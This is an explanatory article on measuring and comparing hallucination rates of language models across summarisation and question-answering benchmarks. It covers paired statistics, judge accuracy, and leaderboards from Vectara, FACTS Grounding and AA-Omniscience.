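A comparison of two models becomes more precise if both respond to the same items and the researcher compares them item by item. Say that each model summarises the same 500 articles, with these results:

| | Model B hallucinates | Model B is faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A hallucinates | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Model A is faithful | 10 | 435 | 445 |
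| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Model A's rate is 11% and model B's is 8%. Treating the two rates as separate samples, the 95% interval for the 3-point difference runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points, so the models might be equally good. The paired method works from the difference on each article, and the 465 articles on which the models had the same result add little noise. Its standard error is

√{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − (*b*/*n* − *c*/*n*)²] / *n*},

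where *b* and *c* are the numbers of articles on which only A or only B hallucinated, here 25 and 10. The interval narrows to between 0.7 and 5.3 points, which favours model B.

McNemar's test, which Valjakka and colleagues used to compare two prompts for the same judge, also uses only those 35 articles. If the models were equally likely to be the one at fault, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur about 2% of the time.

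Pairing requires both models to be tested on the same items, so it can compare two models on XSum but not one model's rate on XSum with its rate on Natural Questions. If either model abstains on an item, a researcher cannot use that item to compare their faithfulness. Pairing also does not remove a judge's bias.

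## Comparing rates across tasks

Chuang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat hallucinated in 50.4% of its news summaries and 32.2% of its answers to questions. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues' human-labelled dataset, the same model hallucinated in 46.0% of summaries and 51.6% of answers. The task with the higher hallucination rate therefore differs between the two studies.

The gap between the tasks runs in opposite directions in the two datasets. It is 18.2 percentage points in the Lookback Lens data, with a 95% margin of error of 3.6 points, and 5.5 points in RAGTruth, with a margin of 4.5. Both gaps exceed their margins, so sampling error probably does not explain the disagreement.

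### What differed between the two measurements

| | Chuang and colleagues | Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated summaries | 50.4% of 1,000 | 46.0% (434 of 943) |
| Hallucinated answers | 32.2% of 2,655 | 51.6% (510 of 989) |
| Articles | CNN/DailyMail | CNN/DailyMail and recent news |
| Questions | Natural Questions | Everyday questions from MS MARCO |
| Passages | The gold passage between two irrelevant ones | Three search results |
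| Instructions for summaries | Be correct | A word limit only |
| Instructions for answers | Be correct | Use only the passages, or say that they lack the answer |
| Length | At most 256 tokens on both tasks | About 95 words for summaries and 173 for answers |
| Rule | Anything missing from the document is an error | The same, with true additions marked separately |
| Labeller | GPT-4o, shown the reference | Two people for each response |

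The two studies' hallucination rates differ by 4 points on summarisation and 19 points on question answering. The most likely causes of the larger gap are the differences in method that were greater for question answering than for summarisation.

One difference between question-answering datasets is the kind of question they contain. Questions in Natural Questions mostly call for a name, a date or a number. Those in RAGTruth are about daily life, and many need a list of steps or recommendations. These longer answers can combine separate facts incorrectly, which a one-word answer cannot do. For example, one RAGTruth question asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the passages, 3D scans work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model's answer merged the two and gave 20 to 32 weeks as the period for the best pictures.

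The passages also differ. Chuang and colleagues always included one that contained the answer, whereas RAGTruth's search results sometimes lack it. A model can avoid hallucinating by following the instruction to say that the answer is missing, but models often answer anyway when the context is insufficient.

Length probably matters most. RAGTruth's span counts and densities imply that Llama's answers averaged about 173 words and its summaries about 95, and longer responses have more chances to contain an error. Per hundred words, the model made 0.59 errors in answers and 0.58 in summaries, so the gap between the tasks almost disappears. Annotators also marked 251 of the 1,010 spans in its answers as additions that may be true, against 44 of the 517 in its summaries. Without those spans, the density falls to about 0.44 for answers and 0.53 for summaries. Depending on how errors are counted,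 the same human labels can therefore support the conclusion that this model is worse at answering, equally good at both tasks, or worse at summarising.

The labeller could also have contributed, because GPT-4o may make errors more often on one task than the other. But a reversal can occur without a change of labeller. Matys and colleagues repeated the Lookback Lens measurement with the same model and the same judge, and they also found more hallucination in answers than in summaries. Nobody can divide the 19 points among these causes, because they all changed at once.

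### When the better model depends on the task

A rate for one model is of limited use to someone choosing between models, who mainly needs to know which one hallucinates less. That can change with the task too. RAGTruth suits this question because all six models received the same inputs and the same annotators' rule applied to all of them. The table gives the share of responses with at least one marked span:

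| Model | Answers (989) | Summaries (943) | Business records (1,033) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.2% (42) | 7.8% (74) | 28.1% (290) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7.6% (75) | 5.7% (54) | 26.3% (272) |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% (320) | 22.5% (212) | 83.5% (863) |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.3% (399) | 31.3% (295) | 95.2% (983) |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6% (510) | 46.0% (434) | 86.0% (888) |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% (378) | 65.4% (617) | 92.7% (958) |

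Niu and colleagues list 48 hallucinated answers for GPT-4. This is probably a misprint, because the figure would have to be 42 to match their totals for all six models' answers (1,724) and for GPT-4 across the three tasks (406).

GPT-4 did 3.3 points better than GPT-3.5-Turbo on answers, with a margin of error of 2.1 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It did 2.1 points worse on summaries, but the margin of error there is 2.3 points, so that difference could be due to chance.

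A paired comparison would narrow that margin, but it requires the number of articles on which both models hallucinated. The published totals do not include this number, though anyone with the dataset can count the articles. If there are at least 12, the summary gap would also fall just outside the margin of error.

Testing each gap separately also doesn't show whether GPT-4's standing relative to GPT-3.5-Turbo changes from one task to the other. That change is 5.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.1. This is fairly strong evidence that the task matters, although there is only weak evidence that GPT-4 is the worse summariser.

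Mistral 7B and Llama-2-7B show a much clearer reversal. Mistral's hallucination rate was 13 points lower than Llama's on answers and 19 points higher on summaries, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. Length again explains part of this, because Mistral's answers were shorter and the two models had the same hallucination density on questions. Their summaries were similar in length, but Mistral's density was 0.86 and Llama's was 0.58.

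Pooling the tasks would hide these differences. Across the three tasks, annotators found hallucinations in 401 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 2,965 responses and 406 of GPT-4's. Niu and colleagues describe GPT-4 as having the lowest hallucination frequency, which is true of hallucinated spans (485, against 533 for GPT-3.5-Turbo) but not of responses containing them.

The choice of which responses to count also changes the comparison slightly. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* leaves out some of RAGTruth's answers and gives a rate of 4.4% for GPT-4 on 961 answers and 8.1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo on 930. The gap grows from 3.3 to 3.7 points. The paper's method ignores sentences of ten tokens or fewer, so the missing responses may include short refusals. Leaving those out would raise the rate of whichever model refused more often.

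Newer models also change rank between tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o3-mini to judge newer models' responses to RAGTruth's articles, questions and business records. In this method, called FaithJudge, the judge also sees older models' responses to the same source, with the errors that people marked in them. Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) extends the results to 46 models. Among them, QwQ-32B hallucinated in 45 of 150 summaries and 9 of 139 answers, while Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family, did so in 19 summaries and 26 answers. The difference between the two models exceeds the margin of error on both tasks. Some reversals will occur by chance among 46 models, however, so this pair is better as an illustration than as proof.

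### How much rates vary within summarisation

Some of what looks like a difference between tasks is a difference between datasets. Huang and Lane put three hand-labelled collections of summaries into SHAM-Bench and calculated what share of each summary's words people had marked:

| Collection | Who wrote the summaries | Average length, words | Marked words per summary | Average share of words marked |
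|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 124.2 | 3.6 | 3.0% |
| FaithBench | Ten newer language models | 101.2 | 14.8 | 15.4% |
| The 2020 XSum study | Four systems trained on XSum | 20.5 | 9.5 | 46.6% |

The highest rate is about fifteen times the lowest, though all three are for summaries of news or encyclopedia articles. Huang and Lane suggest that differences in annotation guidelines and models explain much of the variation. The choice of passages and training data also matters. FaithBench favours passages on which automatic detectors disagree, and the systems in the 2020 study were trained on XSum references that often include information missing from the article. Those systems predate large language models, although Huang and Lane say modern ones wrote their benchmark's responses.

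This comparison also depends on the unit. A FaithBench summary contains more marked words than one from the 2020 study, but it is five times as long, so a smaller share of its words is marked.

An average over such different collections is a poor measure of how often models hallucinate on a task. SHAM-Bench's average rate for summarisation is 29.4%, about seven times the 4.1% for questions with a passage. However, more than half of the summaries come from the 2020 study, and without them the summarisation rate drops to 8.6%. All the questions with a passage come from RAGTruth, so the closest comparison is with RAGTruth's own summaries, which have a lower rate than the questions, at 3.0%.

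FaithJudge is a cleaner test of how much the articles matter, because the models, the request and the judge stay the same. Tamber and colleagues published counts for 12 models on 72 passages from FaithBench and 150 news articles from RAGTruth. Together, the models hallucinated in 344 of 864 FaithBench summaries (39.8%) and 180 of 1,800 RAGTruth summaries (10.0%). Some of this fourfold difference may come from the judge, which is less accurate on FaithBench, but the obvious explanation is that FaithBench's passages are deliberately difficult.

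Changing the articles also reordered the models. The 12 models' results have a rank correlation of only 0.29 between the two sets of summaries, compared with 0.67 between RAGTruth's summaries and its questions. This difference could be due to chance, because there are so few models and many of them are separated by two or three responses. Still, the results don't support the assumption that two summarisation sets are more alike than a summarisation set and a question set.

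### Two measures under one name

Every figure so far has been the share of responses or words that a labeller found unsupported. Many papers use one measure for summaries and another for answers, then report both as hallucination.

Chuang and colleagues did this when they used their detector to guide a model's writing, as the table below shows. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) tests another detector. It defines hallucination on CNN/DailyMail as inconsistency with the article, and on Natural Questions as an answer that differs from the dataset's.

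In *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024) scored summaries by ROUGE-L and closed-book answers to Natural Questions by exact match. They also used NQ-Swap, a set of altered passages like those of Longpre and colleagues.

| Work | News summaries | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Share that GPT-4o finds fully supported: from 49.0% to 58.6%, up 9.6 points | Share that contain a listed answer: from 71.2% to 74.2%, up 3.0 points |
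| *What are Models Thinking about?* | Consistency with the article | Agreement with the listed answer |
| Hong and colleagues | Word overlap with the reference summary | Exact match with the listed answer, closed-book; exact match with the substitute on altered passages |

On Natural Questions, a correct answer with an unsupported addition already passes, so guidance cannot improve its score by removing the addition. The top row therefore does not show that guidance helps summaries three times as much as answers.

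In the same paper, GPT-4o judged 67.8% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's unguided answers to be free of errors, while 71.2% contained a listed answer. Switching measures therefore moved the score by 3.4 points for the same model and questions, more than the 3.0 points gained from guidance. Chuang and colleagues could have put both improvements on one scale by having GPT-4o judge the guided answers too.

Converting the gains to relative reductions does not make them comparable, because a failure means something different in each task. The share of failures fell by 18.8% on XSum and by about 10% on Natural Questions.

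Hong and colleagues averaged their measures into two scores. Their "faithfulness score" is the mean of ROUGE-L on the two news sets and exact match or accuracy on other tasks, including the altered passages, a school reading test and a test of following instructions. Closed-book questions count towards a separate "factuality score". Separating the two kinds of error is sensible, but the average within each is hard to interpret. Five points of ROUGE-L count the same as five points of accuracy, although ROUGE-L scores usually vary less.

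ROUGE-L rewards resemblance to the references, and XSum's references contain unsupported facts, so a model could raise its faithfulness score by adding such facts. Hong and colleagues report that further training to follow instructions raises faithfulness. Their scores rose for five of the seven trained models and fell for Vicuna and Zephyr. They attribute Mistral 7B's rise from 38.6 to 43.3 mainly to the instruction-following and summarisation tasks. The gain on summarisation may mean that the trained model's summaries were more faithful, or only that they looked more like the references.

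*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (2024), a later comparison of model architectures, uses the same group of tasks and also averages the scores in each category. The scores on the altered passages alone would better show whether an architecture affects grounding.

### Comparisons that hold

The safest comparison is between models that received the same items and instructions and whose outputs were labelled in the same way. It supports a statement such as "GPT-4 hallucinated in fewer of its RAGTruth answers than GPT-3.5-Turbo did", which is true regardless of how the two models compare on summaries.

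Comparing rates with and without a method is fairly safe within one task. The Lookback Lens results support the claim that guidance helped in both tests, but they do not show in which test it helped more. The comparison also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on guided and unguided text. Hand-labelling a small sample of each could check this.

Researchers can compare model rankings across tasks by ranking the models separately on each task and checking whether the rankings agree. In RAGTruth, both GPT models hallucinated far less than the four open models on all three tasks. The gap between the two groups was smallest on summaries, at about 15 points. Larger Llama models also hallucinated less than smaller ones on answers and summaries, but on business records the 13B model did worse than the 7B one. Differences of a few points, like that between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, are the least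 likely to hold across tasks.

Rankings also survive a change of judge better than rates do. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's responses to 511 sources, as well as their own:

| Responses from | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

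The number of o3-mini's responses counted as hallucinated ranges from 29 to 94, depending on the judge. But Llama 4 Maverick comes last in every column, and the other two models swap places only where they are two responses apart. If researchers use one judge for summaries and another for answers, the judges alone could account for a difference between the rates.

### A matched comparison

None of this answers the original question, which is whether a model hallucinates more when it summarises a text or when it answers questions about one. A fair test would give the model the same texts for both tasks and change only the request. It could work as follows:

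1. Collect 1,000 articles, preferably newer than the models' training data, in a narrow range of lengths.
2. For each article, write a question that the article answers and whose full answer needs several facts.
3. Give the model the article with a request for a summary and, in a separate session, the article with the question. Use the same instruction to rely only on the article, the same way to abstain and the same word limit.
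4. Apply one rule to all the responses, including one decision about true additions.
5. Have people label a random sample from each task, and use it to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on summaries and on answers separately.
6. Compare the summary and the answer for each article as a pair.

The second step matters because of length. A question about the Humber Bridge passage such as "How strong were the gusts?" takes a few words to answer, and no word limit will make that answer comparable with a summary. "How did the wind affect traffic on the bridge, and for how long?" needs about the same facts as a summary. Researchers should set a target length, such as 60 to 80 words, rather than only a maximum, because a model can stop well short of a maximum. They should also report the actual lengths.

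The broader a question about an article is, the more its answer resembles a summary, and the less the experiment tests question answering as people normally use it. No design can completely remove this difficulty, but adding a narrow question for each article would help. Both questions would be about the same article, so if the narrow answers contained fewer errors than the broad ones, the difference would show how much asking for less reduces errors.

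Using the same articles for both tasks also allows the responses to be paired. Suppose that, of 500 articles, the model hallucinates in both responses for 15, only in the summary for 40 and only in the answer for 25. Its hallucination rates are then 11% for summaries and 8% for answers. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points, which includes zero, so 500 articles are not quite enough to show that the rates differ. With the same proportions in 1,000 articles, the interval would run from 0.8 to 5.2 points.

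The fifth step is necessary because a judge can work on one task and fail on the other. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports this problem with HHEM, a detector from Vectara, which worked on short answers but passed nearly every long summary. HHEM gives the whole response one score, and a few false sentences among many correct ones barely lower that score. A comparison that relied on HHEM would make summarisation look less prone to hallucination than it is.

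Checking each claim separately does not fully solve the problem. Tamber and colleagues tried this with a later version of HHEM on RAGTruth's summaries. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose only from 64.4% to 67.7%, and the average of the F1 scores for faithful and hallucinated summaries fell from 67.1 to 56.1.

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can produce very different hallucination rates. Suppose one has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, and the other has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%. If the true hallucination rate is 10%, the first judge's measured rate is 12% and the second's is 32%. Equal balanced accuracy on two tasks therefore does not guarantee that the rates are comparable, and researchers need to publish sensitivity and specificity as well.

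### Studies that come close

FaithJudge is the closest published approach to this design. Vectara used almost the same instructions for each task, telling the model to rely strictly on the supplied text, use no outside knowledge, and write a "concise" summary or answer. One judge labelled all the responses. Its balanced accuracy against human labels was unusually similar for RAGTruth's summaries (84.9%) and questions (85.4%).

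On those two sets, the 12 models in the paper hallucinated in 10.0% of summaries and 6.1% of answers. Eleven of the models had a higher rate on summaries, and Mistral Small's two rates were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. This suggests that summarisation was harder than question answering for these models, whereas the human labels showed the opposite for Llama-2-7B.

The 3.9-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks because all 12 models were tested on the same 150 articles and 139 questions. If the models tended to fail on the same sources, its margin of error could be as wide as 6 points. The articles and questions were also unrelated, and "concise" sets only a loose limit on length, so a model may write a paragraph for an article and a sentence for a question.

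Two choices by Tamber and colleagues also make the rates harder to compare. They removed every source on which none of RAGTruth's original models had hallucinated. This raises the rates on both tasks, perhaps by different amounts, because such sources may be more common in one task than in the other. They also counted invalid responses as hallucinations, such as a summary that does not meaningfully cover its article, although these responses may contain no unsupported statements.

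The judge's accuracy figures come from the older models' responses, because only those have human labels. Its accuracy may differ more between summaries and answers when the responses come from newer models. A few hundred new human labels for each task would show whether it does.

In RAGTruth, the same pool of trained annotators labelled both tasks by the same rule, so the comparison does not depend on an automated judge. But only the question-answering prompt told models to rely solely on the passages, which may have led them to add less outside information when answering questions than when summarising. The Lookback Lens data used the same model, judge and maximum length for both tasks, but the source texts and expected response lengths differed.

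Even a perfect matched comparison would leave out the difficulty of combining sources, because it uses only one article per question. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that question-answering systems often draw on several sources, which may repeat, complete or contradict one another. The matched design would show how the request itself affects the hallucination rate, and a second experiment could then add conflicting passages to measure their additional effect.

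### What a report of a hallucination rate should state

Most published rates will never come from a matched design. Readers can still judge which comparisons are fair if the report gives:

- the dataset, the number of items, and which items the researchers removed and why;
- all the text that the model received, including the number of passages and whether one of them contains the answer;
- the exact prompt, any length limit or permission to abstain, and the average length of the responses on each task;
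- the labelling rule, with its treatment of true additions and reasonable inferences;
- who or what applied the rule, whether they saw a reference, and their sensitivity and specificity on each task;
- the unit of the rate, the two counts behind it, the number of abstentions and a confidence interval.

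## Checking published rates for current models

Most of the hallucination rates people quote for current models come from public leaderboards. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, these rates range from 1.4% to 81%. Both figures can be correct, because the publishers gave the model different texts, or no text at all, and divided its errors by different totals.

### How Vectara arrives at a rate

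The best-known leaderboard for summaries belongs to Vectara, which has run it since 2023. In the current version, Vectara treats every model in the same way:

1. It sends the model an article with a request for a "concise and factual summary". The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, to infer nothing, to keep the passage's tone and to write no more than 20% of its length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying that it cannot summarise it.
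2. Vectara's detector, HHEM, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
3. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.
4. Vectara divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of articles that the model summarised.

The threshold turns a graded score into a yes or no, so a summary scoring 0.49 counts the same as one scoring 0.01, and one scoring 0.51 counts as free of errors. The published rate therefore doesn't show how serious the errors are.

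Vectara excludes refusals when it calculates a model's hallucination rate, which is why it also publishes an answer rate. On its *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 2025, Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, had a hallucination rate of 1.1%, the same as an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Kimi answered only 89.5% of the requests, while Gemini answered 95.1%. Vectara's later chart of the best 25 models excludes any with an answer rate below 95%.

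Summary length affects the hallucination rate, so it also helps to read the average length alongside the rate. In August 2025 the average ranged from 21 words for Flan-T5-large, an older Google model, to 202 for QwQ-32B-Preview.

### The same models on harder articles

Until late 2025, Vectara used 1,000 documents, mostly from CNN/DailyMail. Their median length was about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer, which is hardly enough to need a summary. Some models refused certain documents because of content filters, so Vectara calculated the rates on the 831 that every model had summarised.

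By August 2025, the ten best models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.3%, or about 5 to 11 hallucinated summaries on 831 documents. That range is too narrow to rank the models with any confidence. Vectara gave the closeness of the top scores as a reason for replacing the document set.

The new set has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara rates about half of them as highly complex. Its example of a simple text is a journalist's account of her panic attacks, and its complex example is a page from a chip manual about the pins that control how the device starts up. The articles are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from checking the labels.

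| Model | Original set, August 2025 | New set, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% with high reasoning effort, 4.9% with minimal | Above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3%, or 7.7% for a later version | Above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No figure; 4.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 | Above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No figure | 13.6% |

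GPT-5's rate at least doubled on the new articles, whichever reasoning setting Vectara used for them. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, hardly changed, and the model ranked first. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had ranked ahead of it on the short documents. DeepSeek-R1's rate may not have risen at all.

None of these models became worse between August and the end of the year. Vectara attributes the higher rates to longer and more difficult articles. Its breakdowns support this, since rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with length. But Vectara changed the prompt at the same time. The old prompt described the model as a chatbot answering questions from a passage and set no limit on length. The new one limits a summary to 20% of the passage's length, so a 217-word passage allows 43 words, while a 32,000-token article allows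 6,400 tokens, which leaves far more room for an error. Running the old documents with the new prompt would show how much of the rise came from the prompt and how much from the articles.

Someone who finds a rate for one of these models therefore needs to know the date of that rate. A figure near 1% almost certainly comes from the old set, so it should not appear in the same chart as figures from the new one.

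### How far to trust the detector

Vectara's announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering HHEM and a hallucination correction tool to anyone who needs them, and high published rates help advertise both products. Vectara's own model also came fifth in the old ranking, with a rate of 0.9%. These commercial interests are a reason to look for outside evidence about HHEM, but they don't show that the figures are wrong.

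Some evidence comes from five older models that appear both on the August 2025 list and in RAGTruth. Both sources consist largely of CNN/DailyMail articles.

| Model | Vectara's original set, labelled by HHEM | RAGTruth, labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 5.9% | 22.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.5% | 31.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 11.3% | 46.0% |

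The rates from human labels are three to four times as high as Vectara's. Vectara's shorter documents and stricter prompt probably explain part of the difference, and the GPT models may not be the same versions. Still, gaps this large suggest that HHEM misses many errors. The order of the models is the same in both columns except that the two GPT models change places, so Vectara's list looked more reliable as a ranking than as a set of rates.

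Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, judged the detector more harshly. They tested seven fine-tuned detectors and six prompted models on four collections of hand-labelled summaries. When judging whole summaries, the open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 76.6% on summaries from older systems, 69.4% on summaries of meetings and 52.6% on FaithBench. Guessing would score 50%. The FaithBench figure is probably too pessimistic, because the benchmark's passages were selected using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. Vectara also says its rankings use the commercial version of HHEM, which may be better.

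Larger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o, with the best of three prompts, averaged 77.4% across the four collections, and no method exceeded 68.8% on FaithBench.

### Giving the judge human examples

Tamber and colleagues responded to these results with FaithJudge. It gives the judge older summaries of the same article with human-marked errors, because mistakes in one summary often help to identify mistakes in another. For each marked span, it also gives the judge the related part of the article and the annotators' label.

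FaithBench has ten labelled summaries of each passage. To test the method on it, the researchers hid one summary's labels and gave the judge the other nine labelled summaries as examples. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the examples raised balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0% on the clear cases. When borderline summaries also counted as hallucinated, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 77.6%.

The judge's mistakes went in both directions:

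| Annotators' label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

Tamber and colleagues say the judge tends to miss hallucinations, which is true of the weaker models on FaithBench, where errors are common. On ordinary articles, false alarms could matter more than missed hallucinations. If 10% of summaries contained an unwanted hallucination, the rest were consistent, and the judge made mistakes at the rates in the table, it would flag about 20% of the summaries.

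FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking than that of Vectara's leaderboard. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put 6 in the opposite order from the annotators, and the leaderboard put 16. The comparison gives FaithJudge an advantage, because its ranking was based on the same articles that the annotators had read, while the leaderboard's was based on a much larger set of documents.

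The method's main limitation is that it needs human labels for every article. Researchers can test any new model on the old articles, but to add a new article they must first pay annotators to label several summaries of it. The judge also caught fewer hallucinations when it had fewer labelled examples. The articles are public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

A FaithJudge rate also depends on the mix of tasks it covers. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall rate of 7.6% (39 of 511 responses), the lowest of the 12 models in the paper. It hallucinated in 18 of 72 summaries of FaithBench passages (25%), 14 of 150 news summaries (9%), 6 of 150 business descriptions (4%) and 1 of 139 answers (0.7%). Without the FaithBench passages, which are deliberately difficult, its overall rate would be 4.8%. Vectara's old leaderboard listed a rate of 1.1% for an experimental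 version of the same model.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's benchmark tests models on requests closer to office work. People wrote the prompts around documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine, law and retail. The requests include questions, summaries and rewriting, and each comes with an instruction to use only the document. One document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what will happen to the people who now do the job. The writers avoided requests that need mathematics, creativity or expert knowledge, so a failure should usually reflect poor grounding rather than a lack of skill.

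The current version, which Cheng and colleagues describe, scores a response in two stages. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, first decide separately whether the document supports every claim that needs support. The same models then disqualify evasive responses, which count as failures. A summary of wind energy's advantages and disadvantages would be evasive if it mentioned only "some challenges" without naming any.

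In December 2025 the scores were:

| Model | Grounding score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ±2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | ±2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ±2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | ±3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | ±2.3 |

Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 almost 20 points lower than GPT-5.

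Subtracting a score from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, partly because evasive answers also count as failures. The judges' mistakes are a larger problem. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, and their published precision and recall imply these counts:

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught, of 68 | Supported responses wrongly failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
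| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 (49%) | 42 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 (68%) | 69 (27%) |

On average, the judges wrongly failed 22% of the supported responses. If they did the same on the leaderboard, a model that never hallucinated or evaded a question would score only about 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would be close to the maximum. The judges may wrongly fail fewer responses from newer models, and some of the human ratings may be wrong. But the 26% of responses that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed almost certainly include many that were faithful.

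Google DeepMind uses judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own outputs. This reduces the advantage of any one model family but does not remove it. The first version also had a judge from Anthropic, but the second does not, so any such preference would now help Google's and OpenAI's models at the expense of Claude.

The change of judges also means that old scores can't be compared with new ones, although the prompts stayed the same. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark with an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash in first place at 83.6%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects scores from elsewhere, lists a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, probably under the original judges. The gap between that figure and the 74.2% is more likely due to stricter marking than to the model becoming much worse at grounding.

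### A hallucination rate with no document

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures something else under the same name. Its 6,000 questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and the model must answer without any context or search. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is wrong. The model is told to answer only if it is confident.

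Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as

*H* = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. Correct answers do not appear in the formula. The rate is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly among those it failed to answer correctly, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

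GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate is calculated over the 61% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions. It is therefore false to say that GPT-5 hallucinates 81% of the time, even on this test. The questions are also deliberately hard, so the share of wrong answers would be lower for everyday questions.

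Leaving correct answers out of the denominator can give a model that knows a lot a higher hallucination rate than one that knows much less. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and declines one, while another gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 45. The first has a hallucination rate of 90% (9 of 10) and the second 50% (45 of 90), although the second gave five times as many wrong answers.

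Results from the closed-book part of the FACTS suite show this can happen with real models. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of those questions correctly and declined 1.4%, which gives a rate of about 94% by the AA-Omniscience formula. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and declined 67.6%, which gives about 20%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which avoids this problem. From the net score and either of the other measures, readers can calculate what percentage of all the questions a model got right and what percentage it got wrong. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder set of questions introduced in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini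 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or none to the remaining 37%.

Claude Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible and can check them, and Gemini 4 Carbon for someone who can't check them. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but that figure alone doesn't show how many questions the model answered correctly.

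### GPT-5 on all three leaderboards

GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but it has a figure on each of these leaderboards:

| Test | Figure | What the model received | What counted against it | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, original set | 1.4% (high effort) | A short document | An HHEM score below 0.5 | Documents summarised |
| Vectara, new set | Above 10% | An article of up to 32,000 tokens | An HHEM score below 0.5 | Articles summarised |
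| FACTS Grounding | 30.4% failed | A document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request | An unsupported claim or an evasive answer | All responses |
| AA-Omniscience | 81% (high effort) | A question only | A wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly |

The 1.4% rate is about 12 of 831 summaries. It is good evidence that GPT-5 seldom makes gross errors in summaries of short news stories when it reasons at length, but poor evidence about subtle errors, which HHEM often misses. It also doesn't apply to the cheaper setting with minimal reasoning, where the rate was 4.9%.

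The rate above 10% is more relevant to someone who wants summaries of contracts or manuals. But it is an average over articles of very different lengths and subjects, so the rate could be much higher for long legal documents and much lower for short sports reports.

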